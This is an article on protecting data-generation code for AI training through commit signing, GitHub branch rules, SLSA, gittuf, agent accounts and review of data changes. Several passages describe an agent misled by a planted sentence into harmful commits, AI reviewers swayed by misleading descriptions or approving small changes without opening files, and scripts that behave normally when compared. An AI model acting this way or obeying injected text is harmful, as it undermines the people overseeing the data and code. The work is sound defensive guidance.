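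Gitsign users have no key file that could be stolen or lost. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures on software files in the 13 months after its 2021 release, so the approach works at scale. But anyone who controls Ana's Google account can sign as Ana, so protecting that account becomes more important. According to gitsign's documentation, signing every commit this way means that committing requires an internet connection. The public log also shows Ana's email address, which a team with a private repository may not want.

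With Sigstore, Ben has to check more than the signature, because anyone with a Google account can get a valid certificate. Ginesin notes that `git verify-commit` doesn't validate the claims in the certificate. `gitsign verify` does, if Ben gives it the email address and login service he expects.

### Keys that require a touch

Ana can also keep the private key on a hardware security key, a small USB device that signs without releasing the key. For SSH, she creates the key with `ssh-keygen -t ed25519-sk`. This leaves a file on her laptop, but a thief can't sign with it without the device. By default, the device requires a touch for each signature, so malware on the laptop can't sign thousands of commits overnight. She can also set it to require a PIN.

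However, most of these devices have a light and no screen. The laptop sends the device a hash, the light blinks, and Ana touches the metal. She can't see whether the hash comes from a commit with a pass mark of 0.6 or 0.2. A malicious program could edit `settings.yaml` just before the commit, or request its own signature when she expects the light to blink. If the first touch seemed to fail, most people would touch again. Some devices can also be set to accept one touch for several signatures within a few seconds, which is convenient for rewriting a series of commits but could also let an attacker get extra signatures from a single touch.

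The touch shows that somebody was present. To find out what she signed, Ana has to look at the commit somewhere the malware doesn't control, such as in the pull request on her phone.

Requiring a touch also distinguishes commits by people from commits by AI agents. An agent that edits `prompt.txt` overnight can't touch the key, so the team has to give it its own key, which identifies its commits. If Ana instead keeps an ordinary key unlocked on the laptop where the agent runs, the agent can sign as Ana.

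### Merges, rebases and badges

Even if Ana signs her change correctly, her signature may be missing when the CI job runs, because the hosting platform may create new commits when it merges the change into `main`.

GitHub uses its own key to sign commits that people make on its website. If Ben chooses "squash and merge", GitHub combines the commits on Ana's branch into one new commit and signs it. The merge-automation company Mergify found that this let unsigned commits onto a branch that required signatures. Mergify's *(Un)signed commits* quotes GitHub's reply that it doesn't treat commits signed by GitHub as "less" verified than those signed with a user's own key.

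GitHub's signature shows that GitHub's servers made the commit at the request of some account, so it protects against tampering after that point but not against someone who has taken over the account. Mockus found GitHub's key on commits by more than 30 million distinct author names. If the team added that key to its list, an attacker could edit a copy of the repository on GitHub's website, get GitHub's signature, and pass the signature check. The attacker would still have to get the commit into Ana's repository. It is better for Ben to merge on his own machine and sign the merge with his own key.

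The same key distorts the statistics on signing. Mockus found signatures on 17.6% of the commits in the archive, but only 0.74% of commit authors had signed with a key that appeared to be personal. Sharma and Kancherla excluded bots and commits made on GitHub's website, and found valid signatures on 9.65% of the remaining commits in 60 popular repositories. The 15 machine-learning repositories had the lowest rate of the four fields they compared, at 2.55%. These repositories hold tools such as PyTorch rather than data-generation code, but the people who write data-generation code probably have similar habits.

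Rebasing, which moves a series of commits onto a newer starting point, removes their signatures. The signed bytes include the parent commit's identifier, so a commit with a new parent needs a new signature. GitHub doesn't have Ana's private key, so its "rebase and merge" button puts unsigned copies of her commits on `main`. GitHub suggests rebasing locally and pushing the result. If Ben does this with automatic signing on, the new commits carry his signature instead of Ana's. Git's newer `git history` command used to leave the commits it rewrote unsigned. According to *This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026), the preview of Git 2.98 signs them if automatic signing is on.

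GitHub puts a badge on each signed commit, "Verified" if the signature is valid and "Unverified" if it isn't. By default an unsigned commit gets no badge, so Ben would have to notice that it was missing. Users can turn on "vigilant mode", which marks their unsigned commits "Unverified", but Sharma and Kancherla point out that the badges appear on a page that people rarely visit. GitHub also keeps the "Verified" badge on a commit after the owner revokes the key.

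No badge stops the CI job from running the code. Administrators can make GitHub refuse unsigned commits on a branch, and the job can run its own check before it generates anything:

```
for c in $(git rev-list "$LAST_ACCEPTED"..HEAD); do
  git verify-commit "$c" || exit 1
done
```

`LAST_ACCEPTED` is the identifier of the last commit the job accepted. The loop tests every commit since then and stops at the first failure. The loop must be stored where commits can't edit it, or an attacker could delete it in their first commit.

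### Settings outside the repository

A commit signature covers only what is in the commit. Suppose `generate.py` accepts a pass mark on the command line, and someone starts the job by hand with `--pass-mark 0.2`. Every signature is valid and `settings.yaml` still contains 0.6, but the filter lets through answers it should have discarded. An environment variable or a value typed into the CI service's settings page can have the same effect.

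Notebooks are a common source of this problem in machine-learning work. A notebook is a document that mixes code, results and notes, and the user can run its parts in any order. If Ana tries out a new prompt in a notebook on a shared server and generates 50,000 examples, those examples come from code that nobody has committed or signed. Even if she commits and signs the notebook later, the signature covers the text at that point, which may differ from what she ran.

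The fix is to move every value that affects the examples into the three files, and to have the job refuse overrides and generate data only from a fresh copy of the signed commit. Work from notebooks can go in a separate folder that the training job never reads. Verifying that training accepts only data from the approved job is a separate problem, which requires signing the data as well.

### Weak hashes and duplicate identifiers

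Ana's signature covers her files only through their hashes, so it is no stronger than the hash function. If two versions of a file have the same hash, a signature that covers one also covers the other. Git still uses SHA-1 by default, an older function than SHA-256. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, which is called a collision, and later attacks allowed more freedom in choosing the files.

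The danger to Ana's pipeline is small. In a collision attack, the attacker has to prepare both files, so they can't produce a match for a prompt template that Ana wrote. A malicious contributor could submit a harmless file and later substitute the colliding one, but the known methods leave blocks of meaningless bytes in both files. Those would look odd in `prompt.txt`, though less so in an image or a PDF. According to Git's documentation, Git versions since 2.13 use a hardened form of SHA-1 that resists the 2017 attack.

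The Git project nevertheless plans to move to SHA-256, which it chose as the successor in 2018. It intends to make SHA-256 the default for new repositories in version 3.0 if libraries and hosting services are ready, while continuing to support SHA-1. On 2 December 2026 Nesbitt reported the first preview of Git 2.98, the third-last release before 3.0. GitHub didn't yet support SHA-256 repositories in September, according to DeployHQ, which sells software-deployment tools. Chacon (2026), in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake*, calls the change "incomprehensibly expensive and ultimately valueless". I wouldn't delay commit signing until the move, since an SSH signature on a SHA-1 commit already protects against the much easier attack of typing in a false name.

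SHA-256 doesn't fix a separate weakness. Ginesin showed that an attacker without the key can often turn one valid signature Sₙ into another, which changes the identifier Cₙ because Cₙ depends on Sₙ. In ECDSA, a common signature method, a signature is a pair of numbers (r, s). If n is the size of the mathematical group, (r, n − s) is also valid for the same message, because the two values lead to mirror-image points on a curve and the check uses only the coordinate they share. For other methods, Ginesin added data to a part of the GPG signature that the signing doesn't cover, or wrote a length in an S/MIME signature in a longer form.

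The result is a second commit with the same files, message and author and a valid signature, but a different identifier. GitHub marked both versions "Verified" in every case. Git's own check accepted the altered GPG signatures, and only the S/MIME version failed a strict local check. The experiments didn't cover SSH signatures like Ana's. Ginesin reported the problem to the Git project in January 2026 and to GitHub in March, and neither had fixed it when the paper appeared in July.

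The attacker can't change the files this way, and a CI job that fetches a commit by its full identifier still gets the original. But the attacker can use this trick to get around a list of forbidden commits. Suppose Ben finds a harmful signed commit, removes it and blocks its identifier. An attacker who can push to the repository could restore the same change under a new identifier with its signature intact. Ben should block the tree's hash instead, because it is the same in both versions and changing it would invalidate the signature.

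## Controlling who can change the code

Ben can tell from Ana's signature which key signed the new pass mark. The platform that hosts the repository controls whether the change can reach `main`, where the next CI run would use it. If the team uses GitHub, this depends on who has an account, how they log in, and what each account has permission to do.

Researchers may change data-generation code many times a day, so these controls can slow their work. If Ana tries ten prompts in a day and needs someone's permission for each, she will soon look for a way around the rules. The team can avoid most of the delay by letting her experiment freely on her own branches and keeping the strict rules for `main` and the storage that the training job reads.

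### Accounts, logins and permissions

Ana and Ben first need separate accounts. If they shared one called `data-team`, the history would show only that name, and GitHub couldn't distinguish Ben's approval from Ana's. The team would also need a new password whenever someone left. Separate accounts add no daily work for researchers, though many platforms charge for each one.

The next step is phishing-resistant login. A password and a six-digit code aren't enough, because a fake login page can ask for both and pass them to the real site within seconds. With a passkey or a hardware security key, the browser includes the site's address in what the device signs, so a response given to `github-login.example` won't work at `github.com`. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 attack on Gentoo, a version of Linux. The attacker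 apparently got into an administrator's GitHub account with its password, then removed every developer's access and pushed malicious changes. Requiring a physical key at login would probably have stopped this. Ana would have to touch the device or use her fingerprint at each login, and she would need a spare key in case she lost the first.

This protection ends once she has logged in. Her browser then keeps a cookie that identifies her to GitHub, and a thief who copies it can use her account without logging in. That seems to have happened at Top.gg, a directory of bots for the chat service Discord, where the attackers used GitHub's website to add a malicious commit. Shorter sessions limit the damage but require her to log in more often.

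Least privilege means giving each account only the access its work requires. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, people with write access can also approve other people's pull requests and, by default, dismiss an absent reviewer's objection. A researcher who only wants to read the prompt template should therefore have read access and send Ana any suggestions. Limiting access this way causes a delay whenever someone joins the project, which is a nuisance in a research group where people often switch projects.

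### Rules for `main`

A protected branch is one that people can change only under set rules. By default, GitHub's protection blocks deletion of the branch and force pushes, which can replace its history. Ana's team should turn on several other settings:

- Require a pull request with one approval. Ana, or a thief with her token, then can't change `main` alone.
- Dismiss stale approvals. Otherwise Ana could get approval for a pass mark of 0.6, push a second commit that lowers it to 0.2, and merge.
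- Require someone other than the last person to push to approve the result. This stops Ben from adding a commit to Ana's branch and approving it himself.
- Require signed commits.
- Require status checks, which are automatic tests such as the signature check.

Even with the last setting on, GitHub treats a skipped check as a pass. Anyone with write access can also report a check's result, so a thief with Ana's token could report that the signature check had passed. The team can prevent this by naming the one app whose reports GitHub will accept for that check.

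Ben can still merge on his own machine so that the merge carries his signature. But with stale approvals dismissed, GitHub rejects his merge unless its contents exactly match the merge GitHub would have made, so he can't slip in an extra edit while merging.

The main drawback is that Ana has to wait for Ben, and an approval can lapse if `main` changes in the meantime. GitHub offers a merge queue for busy branches, which tests each approved change against the latest `main` so that authors don't have to keep updating their branches. In a team of two, Ben should comment on mistakes rather than fix them on Ana's branch. If he pushed a fix, neither of them could approve the result, because GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests.

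Ana can try all ten prompts on her own branch and open a pull request for the best one, so only that one needs a review.

### Tokens and machine identities

A stolen token works until it expires or someone cancels it, so the team should limit each token to one repository and a few actions, and set it to expire after an hour or a day.

The CI job doesn't need a stored token. When the job starts, the CI service can issue a signed statement that names the repository and branch. The storage service checks the statement and returns a short-lived credential. If that credential can create files but not overwrite them, a thief who copies it before it expires still can't replace file 317 of the 1,024.

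Generating three million candidates may take days, and a script with a short-lived credential will fail partway through unless it can renew the credential. The team should build in renewal before it shortens credential lifetimes.

CI jobs also need their own identities. If a job ran under Ana's account, the logs would mix her actions with the job's, and the pipeline would break when she left. Ideally, the team creates two machine identities: one for runs from Ana's branches, which can write only to a scratch folder, and one for runs from `main`, which can write to the folder the training job reads. Ana can then generate trial data without anyone's approval, and none of it reaches the model. This takes extra computing time, because she has to generate the final dataset again from `main` after Ben approves her change.

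### Administrators

By default, GitHub's branch rules don't apply to administrators. The "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" option extends the rules to them, but an administrator can switch it off. Yelgundhalli and colleagues point out that anyone who controls a single administrator account can disable a rule, push a forbidden change and enable the rule again.

Some teams deliberately turn off the "Do not allow bypassing" setting. The public script *A bot tool to temporarily disable and re-enable Do not allow bypassing* turns it off so that an automated job can push, then turns it back on. Its developer had accidentally pushed to the main branch "a few times" and wrote the script to shorten the time the branch is unprotected.

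Ana's team should therefore have as few administrators as possible, in practice two, in case one loses access. GitHub owners can't log in without their administrator powers, so each administrator needs a second account for everyday work. With fewer administrators, researchers wait longer when a setting needs changing.

### SLSA's Source Track

Someone who receives Ana's code can't see whether the rules were on when she merged it. Version 1.2 of the SLSA guidelines, released in November 2025, addressed this by adding a Source Track with four levels. The guidelines favor signed evidence over guesses based on a platform's settings, which are hard to get completely right.

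Two kinds of attestation provide the evidence. A source provenance attestation, created at the time of a change, records who made the change, when, and under which rules. A summary attestation gives the level that a particular revision (a snapshot of the repository) has reached. The table follows the requirements in SLSA's *Source*.

| Level | Requirements | Evidence | The example meets the requirements when |
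|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version control, with a fixed identifier for each revision and a readable view of changes | Summary attestation | Ana and Ben keep the three files in Git on GitHub |
| 2 | Restricted access, identified users, and a history that nobody can rewrite | Source provenance for each new revision, and a summary based on it | They have separate accounts and limited permissions, and GitHub blocks force pushes, deletion of `main` and changes to tags (fixed names for revisions) |
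| 3 | The owner's own rules, documented and enforced without gaps | The same, with the rules in force listed | `main` requires signed commits and the signature check |
| 4 | Agreement of two trusted people on the final version of every change | The same, with evidence of the review rule | `main` requires Ben's approval and dismisses stale approvals |

A revision without a summary attestation is at Level 0, even if the repository meets the requirements in the last column. The SLSA project's proof of concept, source-tool, produces these attestations for GitHub repositories. After each push to a protected branch, it checks which rules are in force and stores the attestations alongside the code. Google engineer Hennen (2025) says it can reach Level 3 without special support from the platform. Level 4 also requires approval of the most recent push and review by code owners, the people responsible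 for particular files, according to SLSA's notes on the tool.

A level applies to a revision and requires each rule to have been in force continuously. Suppose an administrator switches off the signing rule at 14:00, pushes a commit at 14:05 and switches the rule back on at 14:10. The commit breaks the rule's continuity, which can restart only from a later revision. An accurate attestation would therefore reveal the trick that Yelgundhalli and colleagues describe.

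Phishing-resistant login and short-lived tokens don't raise the example's SLSA level. An early SLSA draft defined strong authentication and gave a hardware security key as its example. Version 1.2 lists bans on phishable second factors and on tokens that work for anyone who holds them only as future considerations. It also doesn't require signed commits at any level, because a platform may identify users by their logins. A team could therefore reach Level 4 with passwords and text-message codes, and an attacker who phished both Ana and Ben could write a change as one and approve it as the other.

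### Checking the rules with gittuf

Source provenance still depends on the platform. SLSA's guide to assessing such platforms notes that their administrators can bypass the rules a repository's owners set and change its contents, and can access the platform's signing keys. The platform's software can also have flaws. In 2012, a security researcher exploited a flaw in GitHub to push an unauthorised commit to Ruby on Rails, a popular web framework.

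gittuf, an open-source program by Yelgundhalli and colleagues, stores the rules in the repository and lets anyone with a copy check them. The owners first sign a root of trust, which lists their keys and how many of them must agree to change the policy. Rule files then state who may change which branches or files. For Ana's team, a simplified policy would look like this:

```
rootOfTrust: (2, {Ana-root, Ben-root, Manager-root})
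primary:     (2, {Ana-root, Ben-root, Manager-root})

protect-main: {git:refs/heads/main} -> (2, {Ana, Ben})
```

Each number is how many of the listed keys must sign. The first two lines cover changes to the root of trust and to the main rule file, and the last covers changes to `main`. With three root keys and a threshold of two, no single owner can weaken the rules, and the team can still update them if it loses one key. Ana and Ben keep their root keys separate from the keys they use every day.

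Each push adds a signed entry to a log in the repository. The entry records the branch, its new commit, and the hash of the previous entry, so the log, like the commit history, is hard to rewrite without anyone noticing.

Ben approves Ana's change by signing a separate statement. If k_B is his private key, Cₙ₋₁ the latest commit on `main` and Tₙ the hash of the top folder after the merge, his approval is

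Aₙ = Sign(k_B, (`main`, Cₙ₋₁, Tₙ))

Because Tₙ covers the contents of `settings.yaml`, nobody can reuse Ben's approval of a 0.6 pass mark for one of 0.2. Including Cₙ₋₁ stops an attacker from using an old approval to return `main` to an earlier state. It also means Ben has to approve again if another change reaches `main` first, which could be tiresome on a busy day.

When Ana fetches new changes, her copy of gittuf checks each log entry against the policy in force at that point. The CI job can do the same before it generates anything. An administrator could still switch off GitHub's rule and push a pass mark of 0.2, but the check would fail because the change lacks a second signature. Any developer with gittuf and push access could then add an entry that revokes the push and restores the last valid files. The developer would also have to revoke later changes to `main`, even valid ones, because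 they build on the bad one.

gittuf added little overhead when Yelgundhalli and colleagues tested it on the repositories of Git and of Kubernetes, a large system for running programs on many machines. Storage grew by between 0.7% and 3.6%. Checking branch rules took an average of between 0.0015 and 0.095 seconds per push. With 30 additional rules for particular folders in Kubernetes, the average rose to between 0.29 and 0.59 seconds, and checking 1,000 pushes took almost seven minutes. Ana would hardly notice the overhead because her repository has only three files.

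gittuf has more serious limits than speed:

- The first set of root keys has to reach everyone in a trustworthy way. Otherwise a new user's copy accepts whichever keys it sees first.
- According to gittuf's design document, anything without a rule is open to any key. If the team protected only the three files by name, anyone who could push could add a fourth.
- Developers who use plain Git don't create log entries. Reza Curtmola, one of gittuf's designers, told NJIT, his university, that the effects of mixing the two groups need more study.
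- GitHub could keep serving an old but valid copy. Yelgundhalli and colleagues leave this attack out, reasoning that developers talk to each other and would notice. A CI job that runs overnight doesn't talk to anyone, so the team should tell it which commit to expect.

Yelgundhalli and colleagues also examined seven past attacks, including those on PHP, Gentoo and Top.gg, and concluded that gittuf would have protected against all of them. They analyzed the attacks rather than re-enacting them, but their reasoning about PHP is sound because the attacker had no developer's signing key.

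gittuf is still fairly new. Bloomberg has been running a pilot, and the Open Source Security Foundation moved gittuf from its entry-level "sandbox" to "incubating" status in June 2025, according to OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025). For a team of two, the branch rules and a careful choice of administrators should come first. gittuf makes more sense once many people have administrator access, or when trusting the platform is too risky.

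### How much code AI models write

At AI companies, a model now writes much of the code that these rules govern. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase in May 2026, a figure that is widely misquoted. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google put its share of AI-generated new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code.

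None of these figures is specific to data-generation code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* notes that the share may depend heavily on what one counts, such as whether one includes single-use scripts. Much data-generation code starts out as such a script. Models also do more than write code. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, according to Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

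The volume of new code makes any rule that requires human approval harder to follow. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who shipped 27 pull requests one day and 22 the next, all written by Claude. If Ana submitted 27 pull requests in a day and Ben spent 15 minutes reviewing each, the reviews would take him nearly seven hours.

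Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) found the same bottleneck in data from 718 companies. After companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. As a result, part of the gain in coding speed did not lead to more finished software. A team under that pressure will be tempted to drop the approval rule, so it should decide early which files need it, as all three in Ana's repository do.

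### Whose account an agent uses

An agent that edits `prompt.txt` overnight needs an account to push from. Running it on Ana's laptop with her token is the quickest to set up, but a separate account is much easier to control.

| | Ana's token | The agent's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the history | Ana | The agent |
| What the agent can change | Anything Ana's token allows | Only what the team grants it |
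| How to stop it | Cancel Ana's token | Suspend the agent's account |
| Main weakness | Nobody can tell its work from hers | Ana could have it write a change, then approve the change herself |

If a planted sentence misled the agent into making a harmful commit with Ana's token, the commit would appear under her name, and she would have trouble showing that she hadn't made it. For that reason alone, the team should give the agent its own account.

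According to GitHub's guide to its Copilot cloud agent, for example, the agent can push only to a single branch, never to `main`, and can use only the passwords and tokens the team has specifically given it. Each commit names Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author, and links to a log of the session. If a strange line turns up in `prompt.txt`, Ben can look up who asked for the change and what the agent did.

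GitHub's Copilot coding agent has not always been able to sign its commits, and in 2025 GitHub disabled it in any repository that required signatures. GitHub then let administrators exempt the agent from chosen rules (*Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets*, 2025). The agent has signed every commit since April 2026 (*Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026), so a team that exempted it from the signing rule should now remove that exemption.

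By default, GitHub also treats the agent like an outside contributor and waits for a person's approval before running automatic (CI) jobs on its changes, because those jobs may have access to tokens. Administrators can remove this requirement (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Removing it is reasonable for Ana's team only if jobs on the agent's branches can write to nothing except the scratch folder. Otherwise, the agent's edited `generate.py` could write to the training data before anyone had read the edit.

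Giving a coding agent its own account creates a loophole in the approval rule, because the person who started the task could approve the agent's change from their own account. GitHub closes this loophole for Copilot by not letting the person who assigned the task give the required approval, according to its 2025 documentation. A team that builds its own agent has to enforce this itself by treating whoever started the task as the author.

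Since September 2026, administrators can also let Copilot's review count as a required approval, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default. If it were on, Ana could ask one agent to write a new prompt template, get another agent's approval, and merge the template without any human having read it. Administrators can limit Copilot's approvals to certain files, so the team could allow them for documentation and exclude the three files that shape the data.

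Copilot's approval wouldn't satisfy Source Level 4, because SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. SLSA allows exceptions for a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies, if no single party can influence its identity or code. A coding agent is a poor fit for this exception because, even if its program is fixed, a sentence planted in text it reads could change what it writes.

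A change by an agent therefore needs two people. Ben can approve it, and Ana, who started the task, can read the final version and merge it. She should also be responsible for the commit, since she chose the task and the material the agent could read. When an agent runs on a schedule, nobody starts the task, so the team has to name an owner in advance.

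## Reviewing changes to data-generation code

The rules on `main` make Ana wait for Ben's approval, but Ben still has to decide whether her change is good. For most software, automated tests help reviewers decide, because a mistake usually makes something fail. But a change to data-generation code can alter what a model learns even when the script runs normally and every output file has the right format. Ben therefore has to read the code and compare the data generated before and after the change.

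### Lowering the pass mark

Ana's pull request changes one line of `settings.yaml`:

```
 filter:
-  pass_mark: 0.7
+  pass_mark: 0.6
```

She correctly states in her description that the filter discards good answers and that a lower mark will cut the cost of generation by about a tenth.

To see what else changes, Ben needs fixed inputs. Suppose the CI job saved 100,000 candidates from the last run, including those the filter rejected, with the judge's scores. Ben applies the old and new pass marks to the same candidates, so any difference must come from the edit. This takes seconds because no model has to run again. The pipeline and its figures are invented.

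| Topic | Candidates | Kept at 0.7 | Kept at 0.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing and updating | 28,000 | 9,400 | 10,300 | +10% |
| Writing scripts | 41,000 | 13,600 | 14,900 | +10% |
| Networking | 19,000 | 5,900 | 6,500 | +10% |
| Error messages | 11,400 | 3,236 | 3,600 | +11% |
| File permissions | 600 | 64 | 320 | +400% |
| Total | 100,000 | 32,200 | 35,620 | +11% |

Four topics grow by about a tenth and one grows fivefold. In the full dataset, the number of examples about file permissions would rise from about 2,000 to about 9,000. The script stops at a million examples, so the total would stay the same and counting the rows would not reveal the change.

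Ben reads 30 of the 256 newly admitted answers about file permissions. In 24 of them, the answer fixes a "permission denied" error by letting every user on the machine change the file. The command works, but the manual warns against it. The judge gave these answers about 0.65 because they agreed with most of the page and only left out the warning. If Ben's 30 are typical, the new dataset would contain nearly 6,000 such answers, enough that the model might well learn to recommend this fix.

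Ana may not have known how the judge scored such answers. An attacker who did know could have made the same edit on purpose, with the same description. Ben can ask for a change without first working out whether the edit was a mistake or an attack. Ana could make the judge deduct more for a missing warning and then run the comparison again.

Ben can also check that the edit does nothing else. A lower pass mark should only add examples, so every answer that passed at 0.7 should still be there, with its text unchanged. A short program can hash the answers and compare the two sets. If Ben ran the altered `generate.py` from the earlier example on the saved candidates, the line that inserts a sentence into one in every 4,000 examples would give about eight of the 32,200 old answers new hashes.

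A malicious script could detect a comparison, for instance by checking how many candidates it had received, and behave normally during it, so Ben still has to read the code. The comparison program, like the second screen described earlier, belongs in a separate repository.

### When the generator has to run again

The saved answers don't help when Ana edits `prompt.txt` or switches to another generator, because the new answers will all be different. Ben then keeps the manual pages, the sampled attributes and the random seed (the number that determines the script's random choices) the same. The generator may still give a different answer each time, so he has to separate the effect of Ana's change from chance.

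Suppose a topic has k₁ examples in the old output and k₂ in the new one, and both runs started with the same number of candidates. A rough measure of the difference is

z = (k₂ − k₁) / √(k₁ + k₂)

If the counts differ only by chance, z falls between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. An increase from 64 to 80 gives 1.3, which is unremarkable, while an increase from 64 to 320 gives 13. With 40 topics, about two would fall outside the range by chance, so Ben might investigate only those with z above 3 or below −3. The formula treats the examples as independent, but several questions from one manual page aren't, so running the old version twice gives a better idea of the normal variation.

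Topic counts can miss a change within a topic, so Ben should also compare answer lengths and refusal rates, and read some old and new answers to the same page side by side.

### A checklist

The sample sizes below are suggestions for a team of Ana and Ben's size.

| What changed | Questions for the code | Check on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | Does it mention a particular product, person or phrase? Does it contain invisible characters? | Read 50 pairs of old and new answers to the same pages |
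| Generator or judge | Does the name refer to one fixed version? Who runs the service? | Rerun on fixed inputs; compare topics, lengths and refusals |
| Filter | Which examples should enter or leave? | Count both groups by topic; read 30 from each |
| Mixing weights | How often will the model see each example? | Multiply the weights out into numbers of examples |
| Random seed | Why does it need to change? | Compare the results from several other seeds |
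| Outside source | Who can edit it? Does the script use a saved copy with a known hash? | Compare the saved copy with the previous one |
| New package | Is the name spelled correctly? Are the version and hash fixed? Could the team do without it? | Run with and without it; the other examples should not change |

Mixing weights are easy to misread. Suppose Ana adds a file of 5,000 examples and gives it a weight of 10% in a training run that draws a million examples. The run will draw from that file 100,000 times, so the model will see each of its examples, including any bad ones, about 20 times.

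A seed looks meaningless, but someone could try thousands of them and pick one that selects the examples they want. Ben can prevent this by choosing the seed himself after he approves the code.

### How often people find planted flaws

Experiments on ordinary software suggest that Ben would miss a lot if he only read the code. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review about 140 lines of Java. Each version contained one of two security flaws. One was a textbook mistake that lets an attacker run commands on a database, and 52 of the 80 people who reviewed that version noticed it. The other was a missing check that let users gain by entering a negative number, and only 14 of 66 people noticed it.

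The researchers then warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again. Another 20 people found it, but 60 still did not. Ana's pass mark is more like the negative number than the database mistake, because the code looks fine until the reader works out what the number does.

A second experiment tested whether instructions help. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants 160 lines of code with two flaws. The code wrote users' passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated hash function.

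| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the outdated hash |
|---|---|---|
| None about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 items chosen for this code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Asking people to look for security problems made a large difference. The checklists had no measurable added benefit, even the short one, whose items all applied to the code. This is a reason to doubt that the "questions" column of the checklist above helps. The "check on the data" column is more promising because it gives Ben new information, but nobody seems to have tested it in an experiment like these.

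The easiest improvement for Ana's team is therefore to put the question "How could this change harm the model?" at the top of every pull request. The percentages may not apply to her team, because the participants were reviewing unfamiliar code for strangers, while Ben knows his three files well. On the other hand, the participants were looking for flaws in the code itself, and the effect of Ana's edit is visible only in the data.

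### AI reviewers

An AI model can review a pull request in minutes, and the best models now find most ordinary bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) collected 1,000 known bugs from 98 open-source projects and gave AI reviewers the pull requests that had introduced them, without telling the reviewers that a bug was present. Claude Opus 5 named the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, and its reviews took about ten minutes and cost about $3 on average. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7% of cases, so newer models may well do better.

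The AI reviewers did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of file, and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. The effect of Ana's pass mark isn't visible in the changed line either. The reviewers' scores dropped by up to 25.5% in two private company repositories, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project. Yang and colleagues also caution that results may differ for configuration-heavy code, and `settings.yaml` is a configuration file.

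A study at Airbnb is closer to Ana's case. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) took 40 vulnerabilities that the company had found and fixed in its own products, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and asked three models to review that pull request. GPT-5.5 found 52% of the vulnerabilities, Sonnet 4.6 found 32% and Opus 4.7 found 18%. With only 40 cases, only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is statistically solid. The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to judge which findings counted, including its own.

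In 12 of the 40 cases, Opus 4.7 reported no problems without opening any files. Most of these involved small changes, such as a one-line parameter, a new dependency, or an edit to a configuration file. Lowering a pass mark from 0.7 to 0.6 is the same kind of change. The instructions to stay silent when in doubt probably contributed. When a different prompt required a full audit of the relevant files, all three models explored about twice as much. Ana's team could also require its AI reviewer to trace where the script uses a setting before giving an opinion, and could give it the table of counts.

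The Airbnb study left out vulnerabilities that took several pull requests to create, as when one pull request adds dormant code and another switches it on. An attacker would have good reason to split a change this way.

These studies also measured accidental mistakes, but an attacker can run a public model privately and rewrite a change until the model stops flagging it. Yang and colleagues found that some agents accepted a misleading description or code comment, so it is safer to have the AI review the change before giving it Ana's explanation.

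The AI may also be right to reject a change but wrong about the reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) distinguishes between rejecting a bad change and identifying what is wrong with it. If the AI rejected Ana's edit because of its formatting, she could fix the formatting and resubmit the edit with the same effect on the data.

**Ben should read the code before he sees an AI review.** In an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers looked for planted problems, sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. They found a median of 50% of the problems with or without the AI's review. Those who had it concentrated on the lines it mentioned, found little else, and saved no time. GPT-4 is long outdated, but a better model could make people even more inclined to check only the lines it mentions. One developer surveyed for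 *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) feared that reviewers would ignore other problems because "the bot would have written it". Tufano and colleagues recommend using the automatic review as a further check after the manual one.

### The load on reviewers

AI also produces much of the code that needs review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer using AI. Total pull request volume eventually rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests.

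| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

Merged changes were no more likely to be reverted than before. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that the revert rate misses slower kinds of damage. It would be even less informative for data-generation code, because people usually revert a change when something breaks, and having too many bad answers about file permissions in a dataset doesn't break anything.

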